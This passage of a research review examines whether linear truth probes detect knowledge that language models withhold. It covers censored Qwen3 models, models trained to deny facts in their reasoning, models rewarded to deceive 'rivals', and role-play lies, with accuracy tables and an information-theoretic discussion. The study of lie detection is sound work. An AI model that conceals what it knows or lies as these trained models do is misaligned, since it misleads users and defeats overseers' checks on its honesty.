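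Both answers in a pair follow the same hinted prompt, so a detector could also do well by checking whether the answer matches the hint, without any information about the right answer. The near-perfect scores therefore don't show that either method recovered what the model would have said without the hint.

### Models trained to censor

No neutral prompt is available when the pressure to answer falsely comes from training. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, studied two Qwen3 models whose Chinese developer trained them to censor topics such as Falun Gong and the 1989 Tiananmen protests. The models often gave false answers to the 90 test questions but sometimes gave true ones, which suggests they had learned the facts.

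The researchers labelled each answer truthful or untruthful by comparing it with a list of checked facts, and left out ambiguous cases. They then asked the censored model to judge the answers in two ways. In the first, classification, they presented the answer as another model's. In the second, confession, they asked the model in a follow-up question whether its last response had been inaccurate or biased.

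Their linear probe trained on 306 pairs, none about censored topics. Each pair contained the same true statement twice, once after an instruction to be accurate and once after an instruction to be inaccurate. The table gives balanced accuracy in percent, the average of the share of untruthful answers flagged and the share of truthful answers not flagged.

| Method | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking |
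|---|---|---|
| Uncensored model (GPT-4.1 mini) judges the answer | 91.8 | 96.3 |
| Censored model judges it as another model's answer | 86.3 | 83.2 |
| Censored model judges it as its own answer | 75.3 | 34.4 |
| Linear probe | 71.3 | 82.7 |

Self-classification beat the probe by 15 points on the larger model and tied with it on the smaller one. Its performance depended heavily on presenting the answer as another model's. When asked about its own answers, the smaller model labeled 52% of the truthful ones as untruthful, but only 21% of the untruthful ones.

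A poor threshold may explain much of the probe's weakness on the larger model. The researchers set the threshold so that the probe would flag 1% of ordinary chat responses, but it flagged 43% of truthful answers about censored topics. On the smaller model, the probe flagged only 3% of truthful answers and 69% of untruthful ones, while self-classification flagged 29% and 96%, respectively. Casademunt and colleagues report no AUROC for this test, so we can't tell how well a recalibrated probe would do. The classification prompt also covers evasiveness, which the probe never learned to detect.

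The facts can also be drawn out of the models' own text, so the probe isn't needed to show that these models withhold information. The models answered more honestly when the researchers had them continue a plain transcript instead of replying in a chat, or first gave them 16 truthful answers to unrelated questions. Further training on general honesty data, with nothing about the censored topics, raised the share of facts that the smaller model revealed over ten attempts from 26% to 73%.

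Hollinsworth and colleagues found that probes did better than a self-report on newer Qwen3.5 models with at least 9 billion parameters. They used the same 90 questions and kept only answers that a judge rated as clearly deceptive or clearly truthful. Every probe had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on these models, while the self-report logit reached at most 0.96 on any Qwen3.5 model. On Kimi K3, a much larger model, the self-report scored 1.00. However, the truthful answers came from only 2 to 22 questions per model, so a detector could have raised its score by recognising the question. The self-report also asked the model about its own answer, the form of question that worked less well for Casademunt and colleagues.

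### Models trained to conceal

Researchers can also train a model to hide information, but they must then check that the model still contains it. A model trained to state that the sky is green might have learned a new response and retained no conflicting information. A probe that finds no lie would then be right, but the test would count it as wrong.

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute therefore trained 13 models to deny having information that appears in their written reasoning. One model reasons that the user is female and uses feminine word forms when translating the user's sentences into French, but says it doesn't know the user's gender when asked.

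They tested three detectors on these models. Two are probes, one that scores the tokens of the answer and one that scores the model's reply to "did you lie?" The third uses only output probabilities. After the model answers, they ask it 50 unrelated yes-no questions and train a classifier on the differences between the log probabilities of "yes" and "no". For comparison, they tested the same detectors on models prompted to lie about trivia they could answer correctly. The table gives the median scores.

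| Detector | Prompted lies, balanced accuracy | Trained lies, balanced accuracy | Prompted lies, AUROC | Trained lies, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier on output probabilities | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

On prompted lies, the classifier on output probabilities did as well as either probe. On trained lies, all three did much worse, but the probes lost less of their ranking ability. The probe on the answer had near-chance balanced accuracy but an AUROC of 0.75, so much of its failure came from its threshold.

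A language model that read the reasoning as well as the answer scored 0.82 on trained lies. The comparison favours this method because Cooney and colleagues kept only the models and transcripts whose reasoning revealed the secret.

Better probes narrowed the gap a few months later. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their transformer probe on seven of these models and one of their own. Its median AUROC was 0.91, the same as that of the models' self-report logit, so the improved probe still had no overall lead.

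### Models that answer wrongly for Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contained Bob. In the addition task, for example, a model prompted with Bob's name accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. They made 96 such models, one for each combination of eight base models and 12 datasets.

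They trained probes only on prompts with Alice and tested them on prompts with Bob. To measure success, they calculated how much of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance a probe closes:

share of gap recovered = (probe's AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the AUROC of a probe trained to predict Bob's answers from Bob's prompts, and the ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained to predict correct answers from Alice's prompts. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between them. Trained on easy questions and tested on hard ones, it had an AUROC of 0.79, with a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87, so it recovered about 75% of the gap.

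The ceiling is close to what a neutral context would achieve, since Mallen and colleagues found that the models' own outputs gave similar values. Someone who could replace "Bob" with "Alice" would therefore get better answers by asking again than by using the probe. The experiment shows that a probe can still recover the right answer when the model gives a wrong one, which is useful if nobody knows which names trigger the errors.

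Mallen and colleagues noticed that when the prompt names Alice, the correct answer is also the answer the model is about to give, so a probe trained on these prompts could learn to detect either. When the name changed to Bob, probes on middle layers usually still detected the correct answer, but some on later layers detected the answer the model was about to give.

### Truth or the coming answer

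*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) isolates this ambiguity in a simple game. The prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should report it correctly to an ally and the opposite to a rival.

Suppose a researcher trains a probe only on conversations with allies. Labelling each one by the true bit or by the prescribed answer gives exactly the same labels and therefore the same probe. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. With rivals, the two sets of labels are opposites, so reversing the labels turns every correctly ranked pair into a wrongly ranked one:

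AUROC for the true bit + AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1

An AUROC of 0.1 for the truth is the same result as an AUROC of 0.9 for the prescribed answer, so a score far below chance does not mean that the activations no longer encode the truth.

Jayabahu rewarded Gemma-2-9B for playing the game until it answered falsely to every rival in the test. At the last layer, a probe trained only on allies had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit on conversations with rivals. A probe trained on both allies and rivals scored 1.000, so the true bit was clearly still readable. Both scores are averages over three training runs.

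The second probe can't have succeeded just by taking a weighted sum of the prescribed answer and the listener's role, because the true bit equals the prescribed answer for allies and its opposite for rivals. The probe must have used some other trace of the bit. But the prompt states the bit, so this trace may be only copied from the prompt, and the result doesn't show that facts the model recalls from training stay readable in the same way. The second probe also had about 700 training examples, twice as many as the first, and Jayabahu did not compare the probes with equal numbers.

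Retraining a probe for each condition can also create misleading differences. Jayabahu used 14 wordings of an instruction telling Llama-3.1-8B to deceive rivals and, for each wording, trained a new probe on the conversations with allies. On conversations with rivals, these probes' AUROCs ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, as if some wordings had reversed the model's representation of the truth. A single probe, trained with another wording and left unchanged, scored at least 0.875 on all 14. For one wording, the new probe scored 0.080 and the unchanged one 0.986, although both had classified every held-out ally conversation correctly. Good results on honest answers therefore don't show whether a probe will work on deceptive ones.

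### Lies told in character

A model playing a flat-earther gives false answers because its role calls for them. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 answers from three models, half in the default assistant role and half in one of 15 roles that contradict established facts, such as a medieval physician or a Party member from George Orwell's *1984*. They count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says as the default assistant, and they kept only questions that the default assistant answers correctly.

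They tested the probes in two ways. In the first, each answer followed the prompt that had produced it, so a probe could succeed by detecting the role. In the second, they placed both the true and the false answer after the same role prompt, which removed this cue.

They also built three tests in which the false answer, rather than the true one, has a property commonly associated with truth. In the first test the false answer is more likely, in the second it matches the character's private belief, and in the third it follows the instructions. For example, a prompt in the third test asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe must score "(13)" above "[11]". The table gives AUROCs on Llama 3.3 70B.

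| Test | Standard truth probe | Same statements in chat format | New probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each answer after its own prompt | 0.628 | 0.899 | 0.980 |
| Both answers after the role prompt | 0.607 | 0.885 | 0.976 |
| False answer is likelier | 0.982 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| False answer matches the character's belief | 0.621 | 0.791 | 1.000 |
| False answer follows the instructions | 0.070 | 0.105 | 1.000 |

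The standard probe trains on bare statements about cities and Spanish translations, with and without "not", as Marks and Tegmark recommended. It scored close to chance on the answers given in character. Putting the same statements into the assistant's turn of a chat, and reading the activation at the token that ends the turn, raised its AUROC to about 0.9. This change accounted for most of the improvement, so the standard probe had failed largely because its training text did not look like a conversation.

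The new probe is also trained on statements about the symbols of chemical elements and, more importantly, on questions with an instruction to give the wrong answer. Each question appears with both the right and the wrong answer, labelled by whether they are factually correct. The probe can't fit these labels by detecting obedience or likelihood, since the wrong answer both follows the instruction and is likelier. Jayabahu's remedy was similar, because training on rivals also separates the truth from the prescribed answer.

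The perfect scores on the last three tests are unsurprising, because the researchers designed the training data to remove those cues. The role-play scores are better evidence, since the training data contained no role-play characters. Across all three models, the new probe's AUROC never fell below 0.900 on either role-play test. But the study compares probes only with one another, and doesn't report how well the models would judge their own answers while in character. Asking each question again without the role prompt would give the right answer every time, because the researchers chose only questions the models answered correctly without it.

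*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) used truth probes to test whether playing a role also changes what a model's activations encode. The probes scored false statements that a historical figure would have believed, such as the idea, held by Darwin's contemporaries, that an aether carries light. On the paper's scale, 0 is the average score of false statements and 1 is the average score of true ones. Training Llama 3.3 70B to answer in character raised the scores of the figure's false beliefs by only 0.05. Training it on a written account of the character's outlook, a more thorough method, raised them by 0.12.

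Sturgeon and colleagues used probes much like the standard one that failed for von Klinski and colleagues, but they scored ready-made statements in the user's turn. Such statements resemble the probe's training data more than the answers a model gives in character do.

They also tested the models by writing one of the false claims as if the model had said it, then objecting that many experts disagree. The model trained only to answer in character stood by the claim 14% of the time, which fits the small change in its probe scores. After the more thorough training, it did so 62% of the time, although the probe still scored such claims much closer to their original scores than to those of true statements. In that case, the model's replies suggest that the training changed it more than the probe scores do.

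## What a probe's lead does and does not show

In Sturgeon and colleagues' role-play study, training changed the model's replies more than its probe scores. Perhaps the model still had the truth and had stopped expressing it, or perhaps the probe missed a real change. Choosing between these readings requires an argument that leads from a probe's score to what a model knows. Written out in full, it has four premises:

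1. The probe beats the best external score on the same items.
2. Its lead does not come from its training labels or from surface features of the text.
3. What it detects is truth, and not another property that goes with truth in the data.
4. Information that a probe can decode from a model's activations is information the model has, in a sense that deserves the word "knows".

If all four claims hold, the model knows things that its outputs don't express. Most experiments so far address external scores, labels and surface features. The claims about truth and knowledge are harder to test, because more data of the same kind doesn't help.

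### Prompts that nobody has tried

A misplaced threshold can't explain the probe's 40% lead in K that Gekhman and colleagues report, but a weak prompt could. A prompt nobody has tried might give a higher external score.

Searching over prompts may improve accuracy much more than ranking. When Villuri and colleagues varied the wording on their logic task, each model's accuracy varied two to eight times as much as the AUROC of its logit difference. On that task, a better prompt would probably not change the probe's lead in AUROC much. But this evidence covers only five small models, one artificial task, and prompts with meaningful answer labels.

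Someone who believes in hidden knowledge can reply with a narrower claim, that the probe beats every external score found in a particular search. A study making this claim would have to describe its search and test the winning prompt on items not used in the search. Villuri and colleagues recommend reporting the logit difference, and a version corrected for the model's bias towards one answer, next to every probe score.

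The conclusion is also weaker, because a probe's lead then shows only that the usual ways of asking the model miss some information, not that every prompt would miss it. The weaker conclusion is still what matters to anyone who relies on those ways of asking.

### Strong readers of the text

Giving a baseline the same labels as the probe has often shrunk the probe's lead, but Liu, Chen and colleagues still found a lead of a few points when they tested probes on kinds of task absent from the training data. Much of the typical lead therefore comes from the labels, but probably not all of it.

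Surface features are hard to rule out completely as the source of a probe's lead. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* includes a test on 412 answers in which the model had not yet stated a result after 48 tokens. A probe on the hidden states from those tokens predicted whether the eventual answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for a few surface features and 0.641 for a classifier that used the words of the prompt and the 48 tokens. However, a fine-tuned language model can extract more from text than a word-based classifier can, and the paper concludes that the hidden states don't beat every method that uses only the visible text.

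No probe can beat every possible reader of the text, because the model computes its activations from that text and a reader with enough skill and knowledge can always match the probe. GPT-4, for example, judged OPT's statements better than a probe on OPT did. To support the argument for hidden knowledge, a probe only has to beat readers that lack the relevant facts. The text-only classifiers in *How High Is 0.6?* are readers of this kind, and they stayed at chance in the transfer tests where Marks and Tegmark's probes scored 96% or more.

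### Truth and its look-alikes

Better baselines don't answer an objection about the labels raised in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024). Training and testing a probe requires statements whose truth is settled, which excludes many claims about philosophy, economics and the future, such as "Humans have free will." Among the statements that remain, "true" applies to the same ones as "true and easy to verify online," "true and believed by most Westerners" and "accepted by the scientific community." A probe that detected any of these other properties would score as well as one that detected truth.

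Researchers can't balance a dataset for scientific acceptance the way they can for answer length, because that would take true statements that scientists reject, and nobody can reliably label those. Popular belief is easier to separate from truth, because TruthfulQA contains questions about common misconceptions.

Earlier, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, found that probes seemed to detect truth until the statements changed slightly. They rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probes on LLaMA 30B, a 60-layer model, and tested them on scientific facts and on negated facts such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table gives accuracy in percent.

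| Layer | Facts | Negated facts, no negations in training | Negated facts, some negations in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 81.0 | 37.3 | 60.1 |
| 56 | 82.1 | 37.3 | 56.8 |
| 60 | 82.6 | 40.8 | 52.6 |

About half of the negated facts were true, so the scores in the third column are worse than guessing. The probes often gave a statement and its negation the same label. For the last column, Levinstein and Herrmann added the positive versions of the test statements and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data. Accuracy rose only to 53–60%. They concluded that the probes had learned a feature that merely correlates with truth in the training data.

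Other researchers have since trained probes that handle negation. Levinstein and Herrmann used only three late layers, and their negated training examples covered a different topic, so the low scores may reflect those choices rather than what the activations contain. Their broader objection still holds, because a probe that handles "not" correctly could still be detecting whether a statement is scientifically accepted rather than whether it is true.

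There is also reason to expect a language model to represent something slightly different from truth. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, suggest that truth signals arise because true statements tend to appear near true statements, and false ones near false ones. In a collection of annotated news articles, two event mentions from the same article were both false about 0.09% of the time, compared with the 0.044% expected if falsehoods were scattered at random. A model that detects a false statement can therefore predict the following text slightly better.

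Ravfogel and colleagues tested the idea on small transformers. Each training sequence contained two subjects, each followed by an attribute, and the attributes were either both correct or both random. The models first memorised the correct attributes and only later learned to separate true from false sequences linearly. In this toy setup, the "correct" attribute is the one that usually follows the subject in the training data. If a model's training text usually placed Agadir in Peru, the same process would presumably lead the model to classify that claim as true.

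Herrmann and Levinstein's answer to the problem of look-alikes is to require more than accuracy. They propose four criteria for a belief-like representation, which it can meet to different degrees:

- **Accuracy:** it is mostly right about things the model should know.
- **Coherence:** it gives a statement and its negation opposite verdicts, and paraphrases the same one.
- **Uniformity:** the same method of reading it works across subjects.
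- **Use:** it helps determine the model's output.

A probe's coherence can be tested on statements that nobody can label. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but a probe's scores for the two claims should add up to 1. Coherence alone does not show that a probe tracks truth. Herrmann and Levinstein argue that a probe tracking another property, such as being believed by most Westerners, would also pass.

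A probe for scientific acceptance is as good as a probe for truth at flagging wrong claims about cities. The difference matters to someone who hopes to learn from a model about things experts don't know or have got wrong, and no labelled test set can show whether a probe works on those questions.

### Does a layer add information?

Suppose a probe does detect truth. Calling the information "knowledge" faces a difficulty from information theory, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another as their mutual information, written I. Processing data can never increase it:

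I(T; f(S)) ≤ I(T; S)

No computation on a sentence, including a language model's layers, can add information about a label such as "true" or "false" beyond what the sentence already contains. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) applied this result to grammar probes in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. If different sentences always produce different activations, one could in principle recover the sentence from the activations, so the activations contain exactly as much information about the label as the sentence does.

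Anyone who knew enough geography could tell from the words alone that "The city of Agadir is located in Morocco" is true. In a balanced dataset, the text therefore contains the full one bit of information about whether a statement is true. The activations also contain it as long as they differ between sentences, even in a network with random weights. Yet Bao and colleagues' linear probes worked on the trained network and not on an untrained one. Training can't have added any of this information, but it made the information easier to extract.

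Pimentel and colleagues' own measurements also depended on ease of extraction. They trained probes to label parts of speech in 11 languages, using either the activations of the language model BERT or a fixed vector for each word. In principle, BERT's activations can't contain less information than the fixed vectors, because they identify the word and reflect its context. But in six of the languages, the probes extracted slightly less information from BERT's activations, by up to 0.13 bits. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers should stop asking how much information a representation contains and instead define how easily it can be extracted.

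Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, supply such a definition. They give the example of an intercepted message in code. The coded and decoded versions contain the same information about the enemy's plans, but only the decoded one is useful to a reader who can't break the code. They therefore measure information relative to a family V of allowed classifiers:

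usable information = H_V(T) − H_V(T | X)

H_V(T | X) is the lowest average log loss (the penalty that logistic regression minimises) that any classifier in V can achieve when it sees X, and H_V(T) is the lowest it can achieve with no input. With balanced labels and no input, a classifier does best by always answering 0.5, for a loss of −log 0.5, or 0.69. If a linear probe on a trained model's activations reduces the loss to 0.10, those activations contain 0.69 − 0.10 = 0.59 nats of linearly usable information. If the loss stays at 0.69 on an untrained network's activations, they contain none.

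On this measure, computation can create usable information, as decoding the message does. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) reaches a similar result with a different measure. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that creating usable information doesn't violate the inequality because processing only makes existing information easier to use.

This is a good reply to the information limit, but it makes knowledge depend on the choice of V. If V contained every possible classifier, the printed sentence would count as knowing where Agadir is. If V contained only the model's own logit difference, hidden knowledge would be impossible by definition. The case for linear classifiers is that a model's later layers begin by taking weighted sums of the activations, so they can easily access information that a linear probe can read, though they may not use it.

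### Information the model doesn't use

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed that a network can encode information that doesn't help with its task. They trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, then trained probes to detect grammatical properties such as the tense of the main verb. They trained some networks only on past-tense sentences, so tense could not help with the task. The table gives the probes' accuracy in percent for one type of network. Guessing would give 50%. "Varied" means that the property varied in the network's training data, and "constant" means that it was always the same.

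| Property | Pretrained word vectors, varied | Pretrained word vectors, constant | Random word vectors, varied | Random word vectors, constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense of the verb | 82.9 | 82.8 | 63.8 | 63.1 |
| Singular or plural subject | 79.5 | 78.8 | 68.5 | 69.1 |
| Singular or plural object | 76.1 | 75.5 | 63.9 | 63.8 |

The probes did equally well whether or not the property could help with the task. Much of the information came from the networks' pretrained word vectors, but accuracy stayed above chance even when the networks started with random vectors instead.

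In a simpler experiment, the networks judged whether two strings began with the same letter, and the researchers inserted a "c" at random into half of the strings. The "c" did not affect the answer, but a probe could still detect it well above chance. Smaller networks encoded it less reliably, which suggests that networks keep irrelevant information when they have enough capacity.

A truth probe could also detect information that never affects what the model does. Probing measures whether information is available, not whether the model uses it, as *What do your logits know?* (2026) notes. Calling such information "knowledge" stretches the word, because we normally expect people to be able to act on what they know at some point.

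Hidden knowledge is by definition missing from the model's answer, so the model's failure to use information in that answer doesn't show that it lacks the knowledge. In one experiment in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a model sometimes chose the wrong value from about 50 candidates. On those trials, a linear probe on the last layer still identified the correct value 73.9% of the time, compared with 2% for guessing, so the model had the correct value but didn't use it. Before calling this knowledge, one would want evidence that the model uses the same signal in other circumstances.

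Changing the activations along a direction and watching the output can provide evidence that the model uses that direction. But in Marks and Tegmark's experiments, even a direction that classified truth poorly changed the model's verdicts. The same direction therefore has to be tested both for whether it tracks truth and for whether the model uses it.

### Confabulation, heterogeneity and deception

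Even a probe that passes all these tests beats the model's output only on some statements. Liu and colleagues sorted the disagreements between their probes and the output probabilities into three kinds.

| Kind | Probe | Output probabilities | What it suggests about knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | Unsure | Confident and wrong | The model may represent its own uncertainty, but there is no sign that it has the right answer |
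| Heterogeneity | Better on some questions | Better on others | Each method recovers information that the other misses |
| "Deception" | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | The model may have the right answer and give another |

Only the disagreements labelled "deception" fit the idea that a model knows the answer and says something else, and these were rare outside CREAK. Liu and colleagues use the word to match earlier work and don't suggest that the models intended to mislead.

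Even on CREAK, the evidence for hidden knowledge is mixed. The probes made many errors there too, and some of their confident correct answers could have been lucky. Before fine-tuning, the probe led GPT2-XL's outputs by 12.4 points on CREAK. After Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the model on correct question-answer pairs, its outputs beat the probe by 4.0 points on CREAK and 6.9 on SciQ, and trailed it by 1.7 on BoolQ. The model apparently had usable information that its default answers left out, but a little training was enough to bring it into the outputs.

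When a model confabulates, a probe can be more accurate than the model's answers even if the model has no hidden knowledge of the facts. If a probe scores a false claim at 0.45 and the model calls it true with 95% confidence, the probe is counted as correct, though its score is close to a guess. The activations may contain a sign of uncertainty that the output lacks, which would help a person decide whether to check the claim. But the probe's uncertainty could also mean only that the probe is poor at that kind of question.

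Heterogeneity means that a probe's lead is a poor guide to how much it adds. Suppose a probe and the model's output each get 700 of 1,000 questions right, but only 550 of these are the same questions. The probe's lead is zero, yet it is right about 150 questions that the output gets wrong. *Conditional probing* (2021) measures what a lead misses in such a case:

information added = H_V(T | B) − H_V(T | B, X)

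To measure what activations add to a baseline, a researcher trains one classifier on the baseline's scores, with zeros in place of the activations, and another on the scores and activations together. The activations' contribution is the drop in average loss from the first classifier to the second. If the activations only repeat information already in the baseline, this drop is zero, however well a probe does alone. Truth probe results would be more informative if researchers reported this figure with the logit difference and a text-only score as the baseline.

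### When the probe doesn't win

A probe can fail to beat a baseline even if the model represents truth. *How High Is 0.6?* gives an example from the board game Othello in its reanalysis of published probes. Researchers trained a network on Othello moves and used a linear probe to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. The probe was right 74% of the time. A baseline that tracked who had placed each disc but ignored the flips that change a disc's colour was right 80% of the time, so the probe seemed to show that the network did not represent the board.

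Other researchers then relabelled the squares as "mine", "theirs" or "empty", from the point of view of the player to move. With these labels, a linear probe was right 99% of the time, against 81% for the baseline. The network represented the board very well, but in different terms from the first probe's labels. A truth probe could fail in the same way if a model represents truth relative to something the labels leave out, such as who is speaking.

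A probe can also fail because the researchers read the wrong layer or token, used too few labels, or looked for a linear pattern where the model uses a more complicated one. Liu and colleagues caution that a model may still use a feature that a probe fails to find. The "absent" case in Villuri and colleagues' scheme therefore means only that their linear probes found nothing at the positions they tested.

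P(True) and the probes on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct all scored near the maximum on Azaria and Mitchell's statements, so the model's activations clearly separated true statements from false ones, and its output reflected this. A tie between such high scores is evidence against hidden knowledge on those statements, but not against the model having a representation of truth.

A probe that only matches asking the model can still be worth using because it takes much less computation. Once a model has read a statement, a linear probe on a 4,096-number activation needs about 4,000 multiplications. Asking a 7-billion-parameter model a 20-token question about the same statement takes roughly 140 billion, and letting it reason first, as the smallest model on the logic task had to do to match its probe, takes far more. For a system that checks every sentence a model writes, this difference could determine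 whether checking is practical. However, the user needs access to the model's activations and enough labels to train the probe, and has to train it again for each new model.
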